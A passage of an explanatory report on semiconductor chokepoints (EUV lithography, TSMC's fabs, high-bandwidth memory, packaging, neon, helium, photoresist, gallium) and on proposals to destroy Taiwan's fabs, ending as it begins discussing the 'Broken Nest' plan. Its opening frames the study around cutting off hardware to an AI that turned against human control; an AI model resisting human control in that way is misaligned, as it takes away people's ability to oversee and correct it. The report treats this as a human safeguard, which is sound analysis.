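# Semiconductor chokepoints and the deliberate destruction of chip production

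## How is an AI chip made, and what is a chokepoint?

Advanced AI runs on chips that very few firms can make. Most of the newest processors come from factories in Taiwan owned by TSMC (the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which prints them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Some strategists have proposed destroying or disabling those factories if China seized them. This raises the question of whether people could also end chip production to cut off the hardware supply of an AI that turned against human control. The answer depends largely on how hard the chips are to make and which parts of the work nobody could quickly redo.

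### From design to server

NVIDIA designs Rubin, the AI processor it brought into full production in 2026, but other companies make it. NVIDIA's engineers use specialised software to arrange and connect the chip's transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. Each Rubin has 336 billion of them, according to NVIDIA. The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It reaches the factory floor as a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

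The foundry's factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The fab lays a thin film of material on it (deposition) and coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist by shining light through a mask or reflecting it off one. A chemical developer washes away the exposed parts. Gas or a chemical bath then removes material that the resist no longer covers (etching), and for some layers a beam of ions adjusts how well the silicon conducts electricity. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer. A chip has dozens of layers, and the whole process involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a primer from ASML.

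This repetition explains much of the difficulty. A fault in the fortieth layer can ruin a chip even if the thirty-nine layers beneath it are good, so a fab's success depends on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Errors also compound, so if each of 1,000 steps went right 99.9 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of the chips would come through without a fault.

A diamond saw cuts the finished wafer into separate pieces called dies. Rubin uses two, each about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, they are made on a 3-nanometre process and sit alongside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). "3-nanometre" is a marketing name for a generation of manufacturing, also called a node, and is no longer the size of any one feature. HBM is memory stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor, because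 a processor this fast would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. Memory makers produce it in their own fabs. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working unit, and they can't be used to train AI until this is done.

The packaged chips go to server builders such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which mount them in racks with power, cooling and networking. Domino Theory's *World's best supply chain Jensen Huang praises Taiwan at Nvidia GTC keynote* reports that one such rack holds 1.3 million components. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, credited 150 supply partners in Taiwan alone, and NVIDIA says the worldwide supply chain has more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries.

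Each stage needs its own machines, those machines need their own suppliers, and no company has mastered more than a few of the skills involved. Most of the sites in this supply chain could still close without stopping AI for long. Other companies can make a cable or a metal frame, but lithography is harder to replace.

### Printing with light

Lithography determines how small the transistors can be. The governing rule, the Rayleigh criterion, is short:

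smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can gather and focus, and k accounts for everything else in the process. A chipmaker can make finer features by shortening the wavelength, increasing the numerical aperture or lowering k.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, uses laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in its most advanced form. Since the 2000s, the best DUV machines have also held a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture from below 1 to 1.35. With k at about 0.27, the rule gives a smallest feature of 38 nanometres, the same figure as in ASML's *Light and lasers*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength reduces the smallest feature to 13 nanometres,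 with k near 0.32. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 8 nanometres for the newest model, which has an aperture of 0.55. A leading fab needs both kinds of machine because EUV prints only the most intricate layers of a chip and DUV prints the rest.

A fab without EUV can use multipatterning, which prints one fine layer as several coarser ones, each slightly offset from the last. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts the limit of this method at the 7-nanometre node, and Chinese firms have been trying to stretch it to 5. The method is expensive because every extra exposure is another chance to misalign. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed investors' estimates that 5-nanometre wafers from SMIC, China's leading foundry, could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 33 percent. If TSMC's own yield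 were 80 percent (a round number, for illustration), each working SMIC chip would cost about 3.6 times as much in the worst case. That would make it a bad substitute for a phone maker, but a government that wants the chips regardless of cost might accept it.

The first obstacle for anyone else trying to build an EUV machine is the light. No lamp or ordinary laser gives off 13.5-nanometre light at the strength a fab needs. ASML's machines produce it by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with laser pulses. Each droplet is 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide and flies through a chamber at 70 metres a second. One pulse flattens the droplet, and a second, stronger pulse turns it into plasma, which glows at the right wavelength.

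Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. Each mirror has more than 100 layers and is polished so smooth that, if it were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be one millimetre high, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Each reflection still loses about 30 percent of the light, as van Gerven explained in the Dutch trade publication Bits & Chips. Ten reflections in a row would leave under 3 percent. A weak source therefore makes the machine uneconomic, because dim light means long exposures and few wafers an hour. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a prototype from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex whose 15-watt output is far too low for commercial use.

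The optics alone contain more than 35,000 parts and weigh about 3.5 tons, according to ZEISS, the German company that makes them. Each mirror must stay within a nanometre of its proper position while the light pulses warm and distort it, and small motors correct the drift during exposure.

A complete machine has over 100,000 components. ASML makes few of them itself, and its *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. The ZEISS subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it, so a rival can't buy the optics there. A rival would also need much knowledge that nobody has written down. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) reports that an ASML engineer told the founder of a Chinese competitor that he couldn't copy the machines even with the blueprints.

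ASML's history gives some idea of how long a second attempt might take. The company shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and commercial chip production with EUV began in 2019. China reportedly had a prototype in 2025 that makes some EUV light. Low and colleagues add 12 to 14 years to that date, based on ASML's record, and estimate that Chinese EUV machines will reach large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2039. The Korean specialists consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that China can produce a viable machine within a decade.

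One company's history is limited evidence. A follower already knows that tin works and can skip ASML's detour through xenon. It can also hire former ASML staff and take older machines apart. Low and colleagues say increasingly capable AI adds a lot of uncertainty because it could speed up simulation, software and the design of experiments. But Chinese suppliers start from further behind than ZEISS did, and a toolmaker still needs a working fab to find out what goes wrong on real wafers. The late 2030s seem like a reasonable but uncertain estimate for a country working under export controls in peacetime.

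### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step or input that few suppliers can provide, that has no ready substitute, and that takes a long time to replace. EUV lithography meets all three conditions, but many things that look like chokepoints meet only one.

The damage from losing a supplier depends on how quickly others can replace its output, as well as on its market share. Suppose one firm makes 90 percent of the plastic trays used to transport finished chips, and its factory burns down. Any moulding shop can make trays, so the shortage ends within weeks. Now suppose three firms make a part that goes inside the chip, with market shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent. All three are running at full capacity, the part has no substitute, and a new factory takes four years to build. If the largest firm's factory burns down, the industry loses 40 percent of its output until someone rebuilds.

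Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. A firm with a 90 percent share contributes

90² = 90 × 90 = 8,100

out of a possible 10,000, the score of a pure monopoly (100²). However the other firms divide the remaining 10 percent, they can add at most 100 points. Squaring gives large firms extra weight: ten equal firms score 1,000 and two equal firms 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index turns it back into a number of equal-sized firms, so 8,100 is equivalent to about 1.2 of them. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

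Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain. The use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. Concentration rises steeply from the software that the public sees to the equipment behind it.

The imaginary tray market would also score at least 8,100, while the far more dangerous three-firm market would score only 3,400. The index covers only the first test. Akimitsu responds that a score is meaningful when the market's boundary is drawn where substitution is hard, and that packaging, EUV and HBM each meet that condition. This seems right for EUV, but it still leaves out time, which is the main consideration when factories have been destroyed.

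The score also depends on what one counts. Akimitsu finds that the organisations that develop frontier models score near 500 when counted separately and above 5,000 when grouped by country. Bombs and invasions hit particular places, so a firm with factories on three continents and a firm with one campus may have the same score but very different exposure to attack.

An input's cost also doesn't show how dangerous it would be to lose it. If a material makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about a thousandth to that cost, which no buyer notices, but without the material the chip can't be made. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China and accounts for a negligible share of a chip's cost. With inputs like this, the threat is losing the supply, and the price may give little warning of how much depends on it.

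Replacement time runs until production volume returns, which may be years after the first working unit. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines (the kind with the layer of water) in 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that pace, China would need 26 years to match one year of ASML's output.

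### Chips in use, chips to come

Destroying a fab stops its production of new chips but does not affect existing ones. The chips already in use are the stock, and the new chips made each year are the flow. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the flow, minus the chips that wore out or were scrapped during the year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 10 million AI chips, makes 5 million a year and loses a tenth of its stock each year. If production stops completely, 9 million chips remain after one year and about 7.3 million after three. If production had continued at the same rate, there would have been about 20.8 million after three years. Stopping production therefore leaves the world with nearly two thirds less computing power than it would have had, but an AI that already holds chips loses only about a quarter of them.

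How quickly chips drop out of use therefore matters, but the usual figures can mislead because they reflect a market where better chips arrive every year or two. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that AI processors lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them. If no better chips arrived, owners would have strong reason to run old ones until they failed.

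Lithography machines also have a stock, the machines already in fabs, and a flow of new ones. If ASML stopped work, the existing machines would keep printing chips for a while, and the shortage would grow as they broke down and planned fabs went without machines. If the fabs were lost, chip production would stop almost at once. The further back in the supply chain a chokepoint is, the longer its loss takes to affect data centres.

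Those machines also depend on their maker, so production can be stopped by remote shutdown as well as by physical destruction. Physical destruction wrecks the equipment, while remote shutdown disables it through its software or by withholding the maker's service, and leaves the hardware intact. In an EUV machine, for example, tin debris builds up on the mirror that collects the light, and the mirror has to be replaced from time to time. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the servicing of machines already installed, James reports.

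A ban on service disables a machine slowly, as parts wear out, while a software lock could in principle disable it at once. In either case, the owner may get the machine running again if the maker relents, or if someone else learns to supply the missing parts and know-how. But if the machine is destroyed, the owner has to start again with ASML and its 5,100 suppliers, assuming they are still willing to sell.

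## Which firms, machines and materials are hardest to replace?

TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and SMIC third with 5.4 percent. Those three firms alone give the foundry market a concentration index of about 5,320, nearly three times the level that American agencies call highly concentrated. TSMC's revenue share is very different from its share of leading-edge chips and from Taiwan's share of the factories that can make them, though people often treat the three as the same. Only the last is much use for estimating what the world would lose if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed.

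### TSMC's share, Taiwan's share and "over 90 percent"

The 72.5 percent is a share of revenue. It covers everything TSMC sells, including cheap parts made with old processes, and excludes chips that firms such as Intel make for themselves. TSMC's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, report TSMC's 2025 sales as $122.5 billion, or 69.9 percent of the market as TrendForce defines it. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, uses a $320 billion market that also includes packaging companies and firms that make their own non-memory chips. TSMC's 2025 share of that market was 38 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*.

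Prices also affect TSMC's share of revenue. Its average price per wafer rose by about 16 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, so its revenue share could grow even in a year when its share of wafers did not. All of Taiwan's foundries together had only about 46 percent of the world's foundry capacity in 2023, according to TrendForce figures in Semiconductor Digest.

TSMC's share of leading-edge chips is harder to pin down. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts it at over 90 percent, a widely repeated figure. Politicians usually apply the number to Taiwan rather than TSMC, and the figures they give vary too much to come from a single count. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said 99 percent in 2025 (Shalal and Chiacu, Reuters) and 97 percent at Davos in January 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News). The figure in a speech on the US Treasury website is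 90 percent.

The famous 92 percent figure most likely comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA. The report used a database of the world's fabs to calculate that, in 2019, Taiwan had 92 percent of the capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had 8 percent. The 92 percent is Taiwan's share of capacity, not TSMC's. It covers chips that are now several generations old, because only the 7-nanometre generation and the first 5-nanometre lines counted as "below 10" in 2019.

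The same two organisations repeated the count for 2022 in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), which gave Taiwan 69 percent and South Korea 31. Samsung opened new EUV lines between the two counts, which explains some of the fall in Taiwan's share, but the drop is so large for three years that the classification of fabs probably changed too. The United States scored zero in 2022 partly because Intel's best process at the time, as Tom's Hardware points out, was still classed as 10-nanometre.

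TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) instead defines "advanced" as 16 nanometres and finer, which includes a good deal of older American and Chinese capacity.

| Capacity covered | Year | Taiwan's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic below 10 nm | 2019 | 92% | BCG and SIA |
| Logic below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
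| Foundry processes of the EUV generation (7 nm and finer) | 2023 | nearly 80% | Semiconductor Digest |
| Foundry processes at 16/14 nm and finer | 2024 | 66% | TrendForce |

So is "over 90 percent" wrong? As a current figure for Taiwan's capacity, yes, on every count in the table. As a figure for working chips it may be closer to the truth, because a fab's capacity says nothing about how many good chips come out. Samsung's yield on its 3-nanometre process sat between 30 and 40 percent for much of 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Take 100 wafers split as in 2022, and suppose that 80 percent of the chips on a Taiwanese wafer work and 35 percent of those on a Korean one:

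Taiwan: 69 × 0.80 = 55.2

South Korea: 31 × 0.35 = 10.9

Taiwan's share of working chips: 55.2 ÷ 66.1 ≈ 84 percent

If the Korean lines also ran at half capacity, the share would reach 91 percent. The example assumes lower yields than Samsung gets on its older processes, but it shows how a capacity share near 70 percent and an output share near 90 percent could both be correct. TSMC's share of the processors that train AI is probably even higher, since NVIDIA, AMD and Google all depend on it and the main exception is Huawei.

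### What factories outside Taiwan can make now

TSMC's plants abroad are the obvious first substitute for its fabs in Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona has made 4-nanometre-class chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The fab is profitable but small. *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) reports that it brought in a little over NT$40 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That was around 3 percent of the company's total revenue of about NT$1.2 trillion.

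AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives a more impressive number, but it counts chips for Apple. A phone processor is perhaps a seventh of the size of one of the two big dies in NVIDIA's Rubin, so counting chips makes a fab that produces small ones look more productive than it is.

TSMC aims for volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Until then, Arizona can make processors of the generation before Rubin but not Rubin itself. Machines are due to start moving into the third fab in September 2027, and the site for the fourth is being prepared, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 and has announced no production date for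 it. TSMC expects about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and finer to be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are running. Its plants in Japan and mainland China make older generations of chips.

Samsung and Intel know how to make very advanced chips. Both had 2-nanometre-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung's is the Exynos 2600, a phone processor, and Intel's is Panther Lake, a laptop processor, with a server chip to follow. According to Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026), Samsung's foundry also makes cryptocurrency-mining chips and the base layer of the company's newest high-bandwidth memory.

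Neither Samsung nor Intel can yet use that knowledge to make chips in large volumes for other firms. Samsung's 2-nanometre yields were still below 50 percent in early 2026, and Intel doesn't expect its equivalent process to reach normal industry yields until 2027. SMIC, which works without EUV, has capacity for roughly 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, and most of that reportedly goes to Huawei. TSMC's target for its 3-nanometre process alone is 165,000 wafers a month.

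No second firm has caught up with TSMC, though customers would pay a great deal for one that did. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* attributes this mostly to scale. EUV machines cost so much that a fab has to run them around the clock, but every machine sometimes stops for repairs. When one machine is down, a fab with two loses half its output, while a fab with twenty loses a twentieth and needs far less spare equipment. A large fab also processes more wafers, so its engineers find and fix faults faster. TSMC calls a site that can start more than 100,000 wafers a month a "giga-fab." It has four, all in Taiwan, and a new one costs $20 billion to $30 billion.

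Filling such a fab takes enormous orders. Intel, which once dominated chipmaking, sold an estimated 190 to 230 million processors in 2023, too few to fill one efficient giga-fab, which might have made 262 million that year. By 2024 Intel was buying about 30 percent of its silicon from outside suppliers, including its most advanced products.

Subsidies also matter. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that building a fab in the United States and running it for ten years cost 25 to 50 percent more than in Asia, and that government incentives explained 40 to 70 percent of the difference. Governments can close this gap with money, and several are trying. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres will fall to 47 percent by 2032, with 28 percent in the United States. That forecast depends on companies finishing the plants they announce, and it counted a large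 Intel plant in Magdeburg, Germany, that Intel cancelled in 2025.

TechInsights describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity in 2026, so even a capable rival has few idle machines to offer TSMC's customers.

### Machines, memory, packaging and software

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, is the hardest company in the chain to replace, for the reasons given in the previous section. It also holds about 87 percent of the market for all lithography machines. But a fab needs more than 50 types of equipment, and a few companies dominate some of the other types too. Three companies, two American and one Japanese, hold 70 to 80 percent of sales in deposition, and the same share in etching and cleaning, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan can therefore each hold up a new fab on their own.

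None of these toolmakers depends on Taiwan nearly as much as NVIDIA does. BCG and SIA counted 32 percent of the suppliers behind an EUV machine in the Netherlands, 27 percent in North America, 27 percent in Asia and most of the rest elsewhere in Europe. If Taiwan's fabs were gone, most of the firms that equip fabs would remain.

High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies. SK Hynix of South Korea has about 57 percent of the market, and Akimitsu gives an index of 4,174. The two numbers together reveal the other shares, since

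57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

so Samsung and the American firm Micron have a little over a fifth each. This is close to the dangerous three-firm market imagined in the previous section: three suppliers, no substitute, and slow construction. The rivals could not make up for the loss of SK Hynix, because doing so would mean more than doubling their output. Most of this memory comes from South Korea, which gives the industry a second vulnerable place. It isn't fully independent of the first one either. The newest generation, HBM4, sits on a base layer of logic that Samsung makes for itself and SK Hynix buys from TSMC.

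Advanced packaging is even more concentrated, with TSMC doing about 90 percent of the kind that AI processors need, called CoWoS. But it is a less severe chokepoint than memory because capacity can be added faster. TSMC went from about 35,000 wafers a month in late 2024 to about 80,000 a year later, and aimed for around 130,000 by the end of 2026. No one has ever expanded a leading-edge fab that fast. Packaging firms such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor already take some of the overflow, but they mostly do final assembly and testing, and TSMC keeps the harder steps.

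TSMC's packaging plants are nearly all in Taiwan, so some AI chips made in Arizona are still flown across the Pacific for packaging. TSMC has begun work on its first packaging plant in Arizona. If Taiwan were lost now, the United States would still have a working fab but very little capacity to package its chips into AI processors, at least for a year or two.

Chip design software has an index of 2,030, and three suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) share 74 percent of the market. Governments can withhold the software, but they can't usefully bomb it because thousands of copies exist. In May 2025 the United States told the suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence, then lifted the order in early July. Those five or six weeks were too short to learn much from, because chip projects run for years and the engineers kept the tools they already had. China also has its own supplier,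 Empyrean, whose revenue grew sixfold between 2018 and 2023, though from a small base.

Five firms supply about 90 percent of silicon wafers. If their shares were equal, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be about 1,620. Their shares are unequal, so it is somewhat higher. The firms are based in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea and have plants in several more countries. Losing any one of them would hurt chipmakers, but wafer supply is the least worrying of the layers of the supply chain that a fab buys from directly.

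### Does concentration rise all the way up the chain?

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, argues that the rise in concentration extends beyond chipmaking equipment to raw materials.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Share held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (largest) | 1,150 | firms |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | firms |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | firms |
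| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | firms |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | firms |
| Tungsten mining | 79% (China) | 6,242 | countries |
| Silicon metal | 87% (China) | 7,590 | countries |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | countries |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | countries |

The rise in scores from AI models to EUV machines is convincing. The continued rise into minerals is less so, because halfway down the table switches from comparing firms to comparing countries. A hundred competing Chinese smelters would therefore score the same as one state monopoly. This is reasonable for Akimitsu's purpose, since Beijing can stop all of them from exporting with a single order. But the two halves of the table describe different dangers, because a fire can shut a sole factory, while only a government can stop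 a whole country's exports. Not every mineral fits the pattern either, as copper mining scores 1,206, about the same as the use of AI models.

Trade data give some support to the idea that inputs early in the supply chain are harder to replace. The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* sorted the products behind American chipmaking by stage and found 30 goods at the raw-material stage, and none at the last stage, for which one country supplies at least half of US imports.

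Akimitsu's point that a cheap input threatens through its loss, and not through its price, rests on a standard result in cost theory. For a small price rise,

percentage change in product's cost = input's share of cost × percentage change in input's price

Electricity is a large part of the cost of running an AI model, so users end up paying more when its price rises. The minerals and gases used to make chips account for almost none of that cost, so a rise in their price has little effect on users. Their small share also gives chipmakers a strong reason to outbid other buyers in a shortage. A fab that spends a tiny fraction of its budget on a gas will readily pay ten times the usual price, and the gas will go to the fab rather than to a maker of neon signs.

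Most of the mineral concentration is also man-made. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu found that deposits were more widely spread than mines, and mines more widely spread than refineries. China has about 1 percent of the world's cobalt ore and refines 79 percent of the cobalt. Other countries could build refineries, but investors face the risk that an established Chinese producer will cut prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. The hardest to replace in the study are tungsten and rare-earth processing, where the known substitutes perform much worse.

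### Five materials and their supply shocks

Market shares alone don't show what happens when a supply fails. Since 2019, each of five materials that commentators name as weak points in chipmaking has had a real supply scare, but none of the scares led to the feared collapse.

If a fab keeps enough of a gas for two months of normal use and half the world's supply disappears, the stock only has to cover the missing half, so it lasts four months. If engineers also cut consumption by a fifth, the shortfall is 30 percent of normal use and the stock lasts between six and seven months. By then somebody has usually found another source.

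Wafer makers melt silicon at over 1,400 degrees Celsius in crucibles made of high-purity quartz, because impurities in the crucible can leak into the growing silicon crystal. The purest natural quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies mine an estimated 70 to 90 percent of world supply. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024 and halted production at both. Sibelco, the larger company, resumed production about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp followed soon after. No major chipmaker reported losing output.

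Quartz easily passes the first test for a chokepoint. It probably fails the second, since manufacturers can make synthetic quartz at a higher price and blend lower grades into the outer part of a crucible. A two-week closure is a poor test of the third, because the trade had months of quartz and finished crucibles in store and the flood ended long before anyone needed to switch. Nobody really knows how fast synthetic production would have grown if the mines had closed for two years.

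**Neon.** The lasers in DUV machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. EUV machines don't use neon this way, but every leading fab needs both types of machine. Steelworks in Russia captured the crude gas, and two Ukrainian firms, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified it. Both firms stopped when Russia invaded in February 2022. Reuters calculated that they had supplied 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon.

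This was a much more serious test than the hurricane because the plants stayed shut. Neon prices rose several times over, but chip production continued. Fabs had stocks, partly because Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had already caused a panic over neon, and laser makers had since found ways to use less gas and recycle it. Chinese producers sold more. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO had begun making neon just before the war, and SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it was getting 40 percent of its neon at home. Within a year of the invasion, half the world's supply had turned out to be replaceable. The episode also fits Akimitsu's argument about price, since the cost of neon soared and hardly anyone who bought a chip could have noticed.

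**Helium.** Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks, and for some of these uses no other gas works as well. It is also hard to stockpile because liquid helium slowly boils off in its containers. Qatar produces roughly a third of the world's supply and ships it through the Persian Gulf, where the Iran war disrupted traffic in 2026, as Klingler-Vidra notes. The disruption put at most about a third of supply at risk, and the United States is the largest alternative source.

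In July 2026 Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, called the effect of the Middle East conflict manageable and credited varied suppliers and safety stocks, according to *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). Huang was speaking about supplies in general, and a finance chief has reasons to sound calm. Production figures are better evidence that the helium supply, though strained, was sufficient for leading-edge chips. TSMC shipped more wafers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, and its 3- and 5-nanometre lines ran at full capacity, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. Smaller chipmakers with weaker contracts may have had a harder time.

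**Photoresist.** Japanese companies make around 90 percent of the world's photoresist and nearly all of the kind used in EUV. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a licence for each export to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning) and a plastic film used in displays. At the time, South Korea bought about 92 percent of its photoresist from Japan.

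South Korean chip output never fell for lack of hydrogen fluoride or photoresist. South Korean firms learned to purify more hydrogen fluoride themselves, and by 2020 imports from Japan had fallen by more than four fifths from their 2018 level. Photoresist was harder to replace. Samsung bought some from a partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, but its EUV lines kept running mainly because Japan approved the exports. Japan granted the first licence in August, about a month after the rules took effect, and removed the restrictions in 2023.

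The famous 2019 case didn't really test how hard photoresist is to replace, because the supply never stopped. A true cut-off would probably have gone badly. Chemists tune each resist to a particular process, a fab needs months to approve a new one, and resist goes off in storage, so nobody can stockpile years' worth. Varadarajan and colleagues add that makers of EUV resist are reluctant to produce it far from home because they fear losing their secrets or their quality. The worry about quality is well founded. Early in 2019, a single bad batch of photoresist at one TSMC fab spoiled so many wafers that the company cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million. Of the five episodes and near-episodes described here, that accident is the only one that clearly led to a loss of chips.

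China makes about 99 percent of the world's newly produced gallium. It began to require export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. China suspended the ban in November 2025. No leading-edge fab is known to have stopped production because of the restrictions.

Gallium may be the weakest of the five chokepoints for AI, despite its near-perfect score on Akimitsu's index. Manufacturers use it mainly in gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which go into radio chips, LEDs, some power supplies and some of the lasers that link servers. Processors are made of silicon, so a long gallium shortage would hurt the equipment around AI chips, and military radar, well before it stopped a fab from printing processors. Supply can also grow. Aluminium refineries already process ore that contains gallium, and Akimitsu cites an estimate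 that existing aluminium and zinc plants could yield five times current production if they installed the equipment to recover it. Since 2023 companies have announced such projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

### Which chokepoints are firm

Neon is the clearest case of a chokepoint that did not hold, because fabs kept working after half the supply was permanently lost. The gallium and hydrogen fluoride chokepoints were broken under government pressure. Helium supply has so far withstood a partial loss. Quartz and EUV photoresist remain unproven as chokepoints. Photoresist is the main concern because it alone among these materials seems to meet all three tests.

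This record is only partly reassuring, because each shock came alone, when the industry was otherwise healthy and free to trade, and chipmakers could concentrate money and engineers on one problem. A war over Taiwan would close shipping lanes, provoke sanctions and perhaps cut off Chinese minerals and East Asian chemicals at the same time. Tom's Hardware quotes a warning from BCG and SIA that about three quarters of chipmaking capacity, along with many suppliers of wafers, photoresist and other chemicals, is in China and East Asia. Substitutes that worked in 2022, such as extra neon from China, might not be for sale.

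Even so, the firm chokepoints are mostly in manufacturing rather than raw materials. Only one company makes EUV machines, and they have no substitute. Three companies can fabricate leading-edge chips, but only one can do it in bulk, mostly in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory has three suppliers, and none has spare capacity. Packaging is a firm chokepoint for a year or two, then probably eases. Nobody can keep a useful reserve of any of these. A fab can store neon against a shortage, but no one has a spare giga-fab, and AI chips are so scarce that buyers install them as soon as they arrive.

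The main fabs and packaging plants for AI processors are in Taiwan, most of the memory comes from South Korea, and the EUV machines come from the Netherlands. Destroying Taiwan's fabs would remove the largest source of AI processors but leave intact most of the companies needed to replace it, including Samsung and Intel, which already make chips of the same class in smaller numbers.

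## Who has proposed destroying Taiwan's fabs, and do the arguments hold?

Proposals to destroy Taiwan's fabs grew out of an older belief that the fabs protect the island. Addison (2000) named this belief in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, argued that a Chinese attack would cut off that supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies, making it highly probable that the United States would step in. Addison compared this to the Gulf War, which he saw as more about Kuwait's oil than its freedom. Addison (2001) repeated the case in the Taipei Times ahead of the book *Silicon Shield*.

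The original "silicon shield" argument was that American companies needed Taiwan's chips, so the US Navy would defend the island, and fear of the Navy would deter China from attacking. By 2021 China needed the chips too, so Taiwan could also warn Beijing that an invasion would end the supply.

### The "Broken Nest" plan

McKinney and Harris proposed that threat in *Broken Nest* (2021), published in the US Army War College's quarterly journal. The paper was the college's most downloaded of the year, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Its title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

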